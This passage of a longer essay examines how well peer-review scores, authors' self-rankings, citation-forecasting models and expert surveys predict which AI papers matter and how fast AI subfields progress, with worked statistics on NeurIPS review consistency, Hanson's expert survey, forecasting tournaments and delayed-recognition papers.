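By 2021 NeurIPS was receiving more than five times as many papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 of them and got nearly the same result. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, while committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Repeating the review would again have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

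The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One set of committees picked 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but they had only three in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Accepting only such papers would have made the conference's decisions more arbitrary.

Agreement between reviewers would not prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree if both judged papers by counting their references. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, some disagreement helps, because the next committee may accept an unusual paper that the first one rejected.

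### Review scores after seven years

Cortes and Lawrence also collected citation counts for the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and for 680 of the 1,264 that it rejected, most of which had appeared elsewhere. Because a few papers have enormous numbers of citations, they took the logarithm of each count before comparing it with the reviewers' scores.

A correlation r is easier to picture as the chance that the higher-scoring of two papers also gets more citations. If scores and log-citations follow bell curves, that chance is

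1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

| What reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with citations | Chance of ordering a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 | 52% |
| Potential for major impact | Accepted | 0.16 | 55% |
| Confidence in their own review | Accepted | 0.25 | 58% |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 | 57% |

For accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.051 with a standard error of 0.049, so it could easily be zero. Reviewers' answers to a direct question about impact predicted citations slightly better, and their confidence in their own reviews predicted them best. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later attracts readers. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

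Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. A statistical effect called range restriction could produce much the same pattern. The committees accepted papers largely on their scores, so the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and small differences between them had little chance to predict anything. If r is the correlation among all papers, and u is the spread of scores within a group divided by the spread among all papers, then the correlation within the group is

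r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scores follow a bell curve and the committees accepted exactly the top quarter, the standard deviation of accepted papers' scores is about 0.49 times that of all papers, and the standard deviation of rejected papers' scores is about 0.73 times. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies about 0.30 among all papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is about two standard errors below 0.15. The narrower range of scores among accepted papers therefore explains a good part of the drop from 0.22 to 0.05, and there is only weak evidence that reviewers were worse at judging good papers than bad ones. The calculation is rough, because committees did not go strictly by scores and nearly half of the rejected papers could not be traced.

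### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than reviewers do, but they are biased. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the median author at NeurIPS 2021 gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%. Asking authors to rank their own submissions avoids this problem, because an author can't rank all of them first.

In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) used rankings of 2,592 papers by 1,342 authors, made just after the submission deadline for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They could match 1,527 of these papers, by 797 of the authors, to reliable citation records, and they counted citations over 16 months.

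Papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as papers they ranked last. The ratio was about two among both accepted and rejected papers. The medians were much closer, at 8 citations for accepted papers ranked first and 6 for those ranked last, so the doubling came largely from a few highly cited papers.

Authors' rankings of their own papers were a real but weak signal of which would be highly cited. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author. Each author could rank only one paper first, so at most 797 of the 1,527 papers, or 52%, could have been ranked first, and chance would have accounted for at most 11 or 12 of the 22. But authors also ranked five of the 22 last, including one that a co-author ranked first. Papers ranked first were about three times as likely to pass 100 citations as those ranked last, but only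 4.18% of first-ranked papers did.

Su and colleagues also conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. Among accepted papers, this result depends heavily on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other work. That paper raises the average for its group of 280 by about 3.5 citations. Without it, the gap in average citations between top and bottom papers would be about 10 by the authors' rankings and about 11 by the reviewers' final scores. The authors' advantage is more convincing among rejected papers, where first-ranked papers averaged 12.4 citations and last-ranked ones 6.4, while the averages for papers with the highest and lowest final scores differed by less than one citation.

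Perhaps authors promote their favourite papers more. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after they removed self-citations, and first- and last-ranked papers had appeared online only four days apart on average. Neither check accounts for talks, social media or an author's choice of what to work on next.

ICML decided to use authors' rankings of their own papers in its formal decisions from 2026. That may change how authors behave, because the 2023 rankings came from a survey and had no effect on which papers ICML accepted. Co-authors also disagreed at NeurIPS 2021 about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

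### What citations measure

Citations measure uptake. They are also some evidence that a result enabled later work, since people who build on a paper usually cite it. But people also cite papers that their own work does not depend on, as happened with the 2012 video system. Nor do citations establish that a gain is real, because a method that beat a badly tuned baseline can collect them for years before anyone checks.

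Early citation counts are also an imperfect guide to later ones. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact*, examined 293,538 papers from all fields with at least one author in Italy. A paper's citations after eleven years had a correlation of 0.39 with its citations in the year of publication and 0.72 with its citations after two years. The 16 months of the ICML study are probably long enough to separate some successes from failures, but a few papers gain most of their readers much later.

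### Models that predict citations

In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a model to predict a paper's citations from only its title, abstract and date. A language model turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a second network converts the list and the date into a citation forecast for each of the next five years. To imitate real forecasting, Li and Jacobson tested the model on papers from the first months of 2021 after training it on earlier papers and on citations available by that year.

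The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking by citations five years later, which means that it would put roughly 72% of pairs in the right order. Its correlation with PageRank was lower, at 0.47. PageRank gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves central to the literature, so it arguably better reflects how much later work depends on a paper. The model therefore seems better at predicting how many citations a paper will get than how much work will depend on it.

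The model's 0.62 is far higher than anything the NeurIPS reviewers achieved, but the model had an easier task. The reviewers had to distinguish between machine-learning papers that were all good enough for one conference, whereas Li and Jacobson used papers from every field on the preprint server arXiv and chose not to correct for differences between fields. Their model could therefore do well partly by learning that papers in some fields get more citations.

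The model also can't check whether the work is sound, because it has no access to the experiments. Two papers with the same abstract and date would get the same forecast even if one team had made up its results. In a separate experiment, Li and Jacobson used the model to choose among research proposals written by another AI system, and a language model graded the choices on scales of 1 to 10. The chosen proposals scored 0.82 points higher for significance and 0.24 higher for clarity than unselected proposals, but no higher for novelty or technical soundness. The forecasts probably reflect a paper's topic and presentation much more than its merit.

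*KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks recent papers on a reader's chosen topics. It moves a paper up if an established researcher is among the authors, after checking that the name belongs to the right person. For the main test, its developers fixed their analysis before looking at the citations of 10,386 papers from September and October 2026. Of the 301 papers with an identified established author, 22.6% reached the top tenth for citations, compared with 11.5% of papers from the same month with similar numbers of authors.

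Either fame or merit could explain this difference. Chen and colleagues found that the ratio fell only from 1.97 to 1.83 when they counted only citations by other people at other institutions, so most of the advantage did not come from citations by the authors themselves or their colleagues. Papers with a well-known name that the tool could not link to the well-known person had a smaller ratio of 1.37, which is mild evidence that the name alone does not explain the whole advantage. But researchers in a field mostly know who is who, and Chen and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate merit from attention.

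They also counted citations in late November, when 80% of the October papers still had none, so they were predicting who would get noticed in the first few weeks. Even at this, the tool added little to a search by topic. Among the highest-ranked tenth of each month's papers, using authors' records raised the share of early successes by 1.1 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

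### Forecasts checked against experiments

Other researchers have tested, without using citations, whether people or models can predict which idea will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and described each one without its results. The task was to predict which method had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was too recent to be in the language models' training data.

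Leading language models did about as well as guessing, but GPT-4.1 got 77% right when Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult older papers.

They also gave 45 pairs about language processing to 25 specialists, with five judging each pair. The specialists' majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, and the trained system was right for 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, either figure could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, so the system's lead is suggestive at best. The specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a careful reviewer would.

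Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached 77.1% with a much smaller model of 8 billion parameters, while GPT-5 got 61.1%. They built their pairs from public leaderboards and excluded close contests by keeping only methods whose results differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations. The training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could learn from work as recent as the ideas it had to judge, which a real forecaster cannot do. Mule and colleagues report that some of the skill carried over to other fields and to Wen and colleagues' pairs.

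Both projects come closer than citations to measuring real gains, but they treat published scores as accurate. If a weak baseline made the worse method look better, a model that has learned what researchers usually report will get credit for predicting that the worse method wins. Published papers also rarely report ideas that failed completely.

Unpublished ideas make a better test. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and its baseline, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

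Those ideas came from an earlier project in which specialists rated research proposals, some written by people and others by a language model. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out one randomly assigned proposal each. Each spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. New reviewers rated the papers without knowing whether a person or the model had written the proposal.

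| Average score for effectiveness (1 to 10) | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 24 ideas from a language model | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 19 ideas from people | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The first reviewers clearly preferred the language model's ideas to the human ones, but that advantage disappeared once people had tried the ideas. The human ideas then scored higher, though with so few projects that could be chance. Within each group, the first ratings were also poor predictors of how well an idea would work. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the language model's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. Each correlation has a standard error of more than 0.2, so the study could have missed a modest ability to predict effectiveness, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

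The reviewers' comments help explain the failure. Many had rated a proposal on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that success was "pretty hard to predict" but that the paper would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments went well. Such a reviewer may have judged correctly how valuable a success would be without knowing how likely it was. After the experiments, reviewers also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

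### Picking a few papers from thousands

Suppose 10,000 papers appear, 100 of them will turn out to be important, and a reader has time for only 100. The table shows how many important papers the reader can expect to find by reading the 100 with the highest forecasts, assuming forecasts and importance follow bell curves.

| Correlation between forecast and importance | Important papers among the 100 chosen |
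|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.30 | 5 |
| 0.64 | 22 |

A correlation of 0.30, roughly what the NeurIPS scores imply for all submissions together, multiplies the reader's yield by five, but 95 of the 100 choices are still wrong. The last row corresponds to Li and Jacobson's rank correlation of 0.62 and applies only to a reader who defines importance as citations and chooses from all fields at once. The yield would presumably be lower within one subfield, because a model gains less there from knowing which topics are popular.

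Forecasts of this quality are more useful for deciding what to read than what to believe. In a test on papers from early 2024, the 5% that Li and Jacobson's model ranked highest received 36.7% of all citations over the next two years. A reader who wants to know what others will soon be discussing could save a lot of time by starting with such a list, although most of the citations went to papers outside it.

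For someone looking for a method that works, these forecasts are useful only for a first selection, because they can't replace a fair comparison with a well-tuned baseline. The specialists' results suggest that reading a paper's description more favourably won't help. It would make sense to use the forecasts to pick several hundred papers, discard those with obviously weak tests, and put the remaining effort into rerunning the experiments from a few of the others.

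Several people should also each fill a few places separately, instead of agreeing on one list. The NeurIPS committees overlooked different papers, so an unusual paper has a better chance if it needs only one enthusiastic reader. Some places should go to unknown authors, because 91.4% of the papers that reached the top tenth in Chen and colleagues' test had no identified established author.

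## How well experts judge the progress of their own subfield

People usually ask a subfield's veterans how far it has come, since judgements of single papers don't show this. Hanson did so in 2012, in the same post where he praised the video demonstration. He asked how far AI had moved in twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human ability. For the areas related to probability, which he knew best, he guessed 5–10% and saw no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. He put the same question to experts he met at conferences, workshops and talks until 2017.

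AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, collected the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The table gives eight of them. Its last column shows how many more years each subfield would need if it kept progressing at the same rate.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Distance covered in twenty years | Pace | Further years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
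| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level twenty years earlier | Not given | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Accelerating | Over 1,980 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing | 180 |
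| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Accelerating for five years | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

### From 5% to four centuries

If a subfield covers a share p of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, then

years remaining = 20/p − 20

Hanson's 5–10% therefore gives another 180 to 380 years. He concluded more loosely that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries". AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later applied the formula to all his answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020. Mitchell's answer alone gives the same figure, since it implied 380 years and eight of those had passed by 2020.

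The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on an impression rather than a measurement. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that distance is measured in feet or metres, while research has no such unit. If intelligence consists of a great many tricks of similar difficulty, researchers can sensibly say they have found a tenth of them. But if it depends on a few deep laws, a field might be one idea away from success and its experts would have no way of knowing.

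Some of the survey's estimates seem to conflict. Faltings and Kautz both said that computers had been at least as good as people at constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier, but Rossi gave 10% for constraint reasoning, which sounds like nearly the same thing. They may have had different abilities in mind. For example, computers have long been better than people at finding a timetable that meets a written list of conditions, but people still have to decide which conditions matter. Kautz also put language at 10% three years after Cardie had put it at 20%, though the field surely hadn't gone backwards in between.

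Hanson did fix one part of the definition by asking people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years before, because hindsight lets people draw the boundaries around whatever succeeded. Someone who joined "deep learning" in 2010, for example, would report great progress, partly because that progress gave the field its name and attracted its members. The precaution is sensible, but AI Impacts points out that some of the subfields that matter most for human-level AI may not exist yet, and a survey of old subfields would leave them out.

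The assumption of a constant rate matters more than the exact percentage. Suppose instead that the pace of progress doubles every D years, both during the twenty years and afterwards. Then

years remaining = D × log₂(1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (1 − 2^(−20/D)))

| Pace | Years remaining after 5% | Years remaining after 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 |
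| Doubles every 5 years | 21 | 16 |

Hanson and Mitchell had noticed no acceleration, but that probably doesn't rule out the lower rows. If the pace had doubled every ten years, Mitchell's 5% would have consisted of 1.7% in the first decade and 3.3% in the second, and it is doubtful that anyone could reliably tell those apart without a unit of distance.

A commenter gave a decent argument for steady progress. Typical AI problems seem to need exponentially more computation as they get bigger. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling hardware speed raises the largest solvable n by only one, so exponentially better computers would produce linear progress. This holds for exact solutions to the hardest cases, but a program that describes a photograph doesn't need exact solutions. The commenter also noted that many modern algorithms would have been impractical on the hardware of ten years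 earlier, so better hardware can make new methods usable as well as speed up old ones.

Other readers expected progress in bursts. One described a cycle in which researchers find a technique, hype it, exploit it and then wait for the next. He or she thought Hanson's projections looked more reasonable over a period long enough to average out the cycles. In another discussion on Overcoming Bias, someone compared AI with the first atomic bomb. Researchers made many small improvements over several years, but the largest possible explosion stayed at zero until the improvements together raised it to 22 kilotons.

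Hanson's extrapolation also treats each subfield's answer as separate evidence. But subfields share hardware and methods, so one advance can speed up progress in several at once. Neural networks for still images, for example, also improved video description. If fifteen experts all fail to foresee the same advance, their errors are not independent.

### The answers in 2026

Mitchell's subfield has probably seen the most striking change. In an analogy puzzle, the solver works out what changed in one case and makes the corresponding change in another. Mitchell had worked on letter puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, contains similar puzzles that use coloured grids. The solver studies a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each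 pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each puzzle has a new rule so that memorised answers don't help, and the first version remained a useful test until 2024.

A harder version followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3, a leading model, scored 3%. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. About 75% of the people who try a given puzzle solve it, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores also rose outside the largest companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the top score in the foundation's annual contest, whose winning programs can run offline, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

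For this kind of analogy, a date of 2392 for human-level ability was more than 350 years too late. But ARC covers only part of Mitchell's subject. It gives the solver the pairs and guarantees that one rule fits them all, whereas a person who notices that rumours spread like infections has to think of infections unprompted. The scores also don't show that AI covered 93% of the distance to human ability in eighteen months, because they measure only the percentage of puzzles solved.

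The third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, places the solver in small interactive worlds without stated rules or goals. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, so even a single model's current performance depends heavily on the software around it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of neural networks, called the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence. He considered the robustness of the ability the key unknown and expected plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

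GPT-6 Astra's method has some bearing on Shanahan's subfield, knowledge representation, which tries to write down facts in a form that a program can reason with. In 2012, researchers mostly expected to design that form themselves. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own compact symbolic notes on each world, including where objects were and what each control did. Marcus, who had campaigned for such symbolic models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated. The ability that Shanahan's colleagues wanted now partly exists, but it didn't come from the notations they were developing. Whether that counts as progress in knowledge representation "as it was conceived" depends on whether one defines the field by its aim or by its methods, and Hanson's rule doesn't settle this.

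Cardie's 20% for language was the highest estimate for any subfield that had not yet reached human level, but it still implied that language would not get there until 2093. The AI researcher Peter Norvig agreed with Cardie in 2014 and added that deeper question answering had far to go. General language models now write essays, answer questions on long documents and have produced original mathematics. Most ordinary tests of reading and writing no longer distinguish them from competent people, so the remaining progress seems to have taken closer to ten years than eighty.

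Faltings's answer has held up, since computers do not usually lose an ability. But a subfield can continue long after computers reach human level. By Faltings's reckoning, computers had overtaken people at constraint satisfaction more than thirty years before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the constraint satisfaction problem 3-SAT.

The lowest estimates look more accurate today, though they are harder to check. If Husfeldt meant explanations of how a system reached its answer, the mixed results of interpretability research suggest that much work remains. Marcus complained that little was known about how GPT-6 Astra works.

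One commenter already thought Dollar's figure for robotic grasping implausibly low in 2014, and as a measure of distance it may well have been. But in 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* still listed folding laundry among the tasks that AI had not mastered. Robots have since folded clothes in demonstrations, but demonstrations don't show how often a robot hand drops an unfamiliar object, and there is no single test of handling objects, like ARC, on which to compare 2014 with 2026. Dollar was right at least that grasping would take longer than language. The experts' ranking of these two subfields has held up better than their percentages, though two subfields are not much evidence.

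### Surveys and tournaments

Hanson's sample was small and made up of people he happened to meet. In 2016 AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in a proper survey, asking how far their area had come towards human ability since they began working in it. Of the 111 answers, 107 could be used to estimate how long reaching human ability would take. Assuming a constant rate of progress, the median estimate was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's answers. Two-thirds of the researchers said progress was accelerating.

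Part of the difference comes from experience. The answers of the eight people who had spent at least twenty years in their area implied 142 years, while those of people with less than ten years implied 24. AI Impacts suggests that most progress may have been recent, in which case a veteran's average includes the slow early years. Acceleration is surely part of the explanation, but it would have to be very sharp to account for a nearly sixfold difference. If the pace had doubled every ten years, averaging over twenty years instead of five would make the estimate only about 1.6 times as long. AI Impacts also allows that newcomers may have overrated the progress they had seen, and eight veterans are too few for a reliable median.

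Veterans had reasons for caution. Muehlhauser describes how AI researchers learned to guard against overclaiming after early optimistic predictions failed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years. Most of the people Hanson asked had joined the field when researchers still remembered such predictions. Experts have made large errors in both directions, so always shifting their forecasts earlier, or always later, would not correct them.

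Forecasting tournaments provide a cleaner test because they record probabilities for events that people can later check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Four of the questions were about AI milestones, and three of those were about benchmark scores.

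| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four events resulted from better language models, so as evidence they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

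The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but this may be only because people tend to be optimistic about their own field, and in AI optimism happened to be more accurate. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on climate technology, where participants were too optimistic. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple continuation of the current trend.

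The pattern was similar in forecasting contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH at first, but by the second year only the researchers had improved. Their improvement was evidently incomplete, since specialists surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI would need years to write a high-school history essay, and ChatGPT came out within months, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

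Some evidence also favours the experts. Asterisk's article checked the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey after six years and judged the experts' overall record "just right". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that one-year forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast from 421 forecasters for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one programming benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual). But they were mostly readers of an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every human task by 2030, so they were hardly typical. Even they expected the combined revenue of three AI companies to reach only $16 billion a year, about half the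 actual $30.4 billion.

Longer-range forecasts did worse on the same mathematics benchmark. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of a panel of forecasters expected (Todd 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

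### Misjudged distance or misjudged rate

An extrapolation can fail because experts overestimate the distance remaining or because they underestimate the rate of future progress. Benchmarks help to separate the two errors, since everyone can look up the current score. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that AI could complete 80% of the time. The panel knew that the figure was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed, so the panel misjudged the rate even though it knew the starting point.

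For Hanson's subfields nobody has a starting score, but one can work out how large an error about distance would have to be. Suppose, generously, that analogical reasoning reached human level in 2026, fourteen years after Mitchell's answer. If the 5% was right, the average rate since 2012 has been about 27 times the earlier one. If the rate never changed, the subfield must already have been 59% of the way there in 2012, because

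59% / 20 years ≈ 41% / 14 years

Few people who used the programs of 2012 would believe that. Even if the true figure was 30%, six times Mitchell's estimate, the rate of progress must have more than tripled. So experts may have somewhat underestimated how far the field had come, but most of their error was probably about the future rate. The atomic-bomb comparison is the main reason to doubt this. If distance is measured by the necessary work completed, including faster chips and larger collections of text, much of it may have been covered by 2012 without noticeably improving any program.

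Experts can also misjudge the present. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The agents had improved in those two months, but probably not by a decade's worth, so he may also have underestimated in October how close they were to working.

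Hanson left physics for AI in the 1980s because some demonstrations convinced him that human-level machines were near. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he put his median date at about 2150 and concluded that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". That is a fair warning against enthusiasm, but it applies equally to an estimate of 5%, which is also a judgement of distance. He proposed tracking how much the world pays for AI compared with human workers, a share that had long been low and had risen very slowly. The share is still low, as OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd, or roughly a thousandth of world output. But it is no longer rising slowly, since the revenue of the three companies in Epoch AI's survey grew almost fivefold during 2025.

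The rate of progress may now be even harder to judge from experience, because AI systems do part of the research. Even a researcher who has followed a subfield for twenty years has seen almost none of the effect this has on its pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

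## What hindsight adds, and how long it takes

Waiting to see what becomes of new work helps only if the later verdict is better than the early judgments of reviewers and veterans, which are often wrong. People base the later verdict on citations, memory and the opinions of prize committees, all of which can mislead.

### Papers that wake up late

Papers with many citations usually get most of them within three to five years, according to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016). Some papers go almost unnoticed for much longer and then suddenly become popular. People who study citations call this delayed recognition and the papers sleeping beauties.

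Early studies counted a paper as a sleeping beauty if it passed some minimum length of sleep and number of later citations, so the totals depended on those choices. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, used a continuous score instead, the beauty coefficient B. It compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its year of publication to its best year. If c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication, and m is the year with the most, the height of the line is

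ℓ(t) = c(0) + (c(m) − c(0)) × t / m

and the score adds up how far the citations fall below it:

B = Σ (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t)), for t from 0 to m

Dividing by c(t) gives more weight to years in which hardly anyone cited the paper. Here is an invented paper with a short sleep:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
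| Added to B | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 0 |

Its score is 29. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year in which citations are furthest below the line, which is year 4 here.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers and found no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. A score of about 33 was enough to put a paper in the top 1%. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard way of simplifying data, scored 3,978, and its citations took off in 2002. Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional, but how common it is depends on the cutoff score. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that users of B must choose that cutoff themselves.

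*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (Van Raan, 2015) cites an earlier finding that the longer a paper goes with few or no citations, the less likely it is to become widely cited, and that this chance falls rapidly.

When a paper is recognised late, the recognition often comes from another field. For about 80% of the thousand papers that scored highest for delayed recognition, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. One of the high-scoring papers from the social sciences, a 1977 study of a small social network, went largely unnoticed for about 30 years, until network researchers began using its data as a benchmark. Recognition can also come late from one audience but not from another. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) ranked some 850,000 papers by how late patents began to cite them. Of the top 1%, only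 5% were also in the top 1% for late citation by other papers.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators now use, are a recent case in AI. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, borrowed the idea from physics. They gradually destroyed the structure in their data and trained a model to restore it. For a picture x, each step of the destruction mixes in a little random noise:

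x(t) = √(1 − β) × x(t−1) + √β × noise

If β is 0.01, a thousand steps leave less than 1% of the original picture's strength. A network that has learned to reverse the steps can turn pure noise into a new picture.

Few people took this up for about five years. *Beyond Equilibrium* (2025) cites three of the papers that revived the idea: one from 2019 by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, and two from 2020, one led by Jonathan Ho and the other by Song. Ho's team simplified the training so that the network only had to predict the noise in a picture, and achieved a record score for realism on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures. Interest grew quickly after that.

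By the standards of Ke and colleagues this was a short sleep, but it could still produce a high score. A paper that gets 20 citations a year up to year 5 and 1,000 in year 6 has a B of 122.5, which is well inside the top 1% but far below the 318 needed for the top thousand. Part of such a rise would come from the growth of AI research, since more papers each year means more citations.

Compute was probably not the main obstacle in the intervening years, at least for small pictures. Ho's team trained their model on CIFAR-10 in less than half a day on specialised chips, so a well-equipped laboratory could probably have done the same some years earlier by training for longer. Compute mattered more for large pictures, because a diffusion model has to run its network once for every step.

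The 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues did not provide good evidence of what diffusion could do. It presented diffusion mainly as a way to make a flexible model whose probabilities people could still calculate, and its pictures were not especially impressive. Later that year another team introduced DCGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. DCGAN's pictures were much more convincing, which gave researchers a good reason to work on GANs. Diffusion therefore got little attention, and few people ran the experiments that might have changed their minds. The missing evidence came from new experiments, not from the passage of time, and researchers could have done at least some of those experiments sooner because the code for the 2015 paper was already public.

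### Test-of-time awards

Several AI conferences give a "test of time" award to a paper from about ten years earlier. These awards are a useful record of considered hindsight because readers can compare them with the conferences' old programmes and some of the original reviews.

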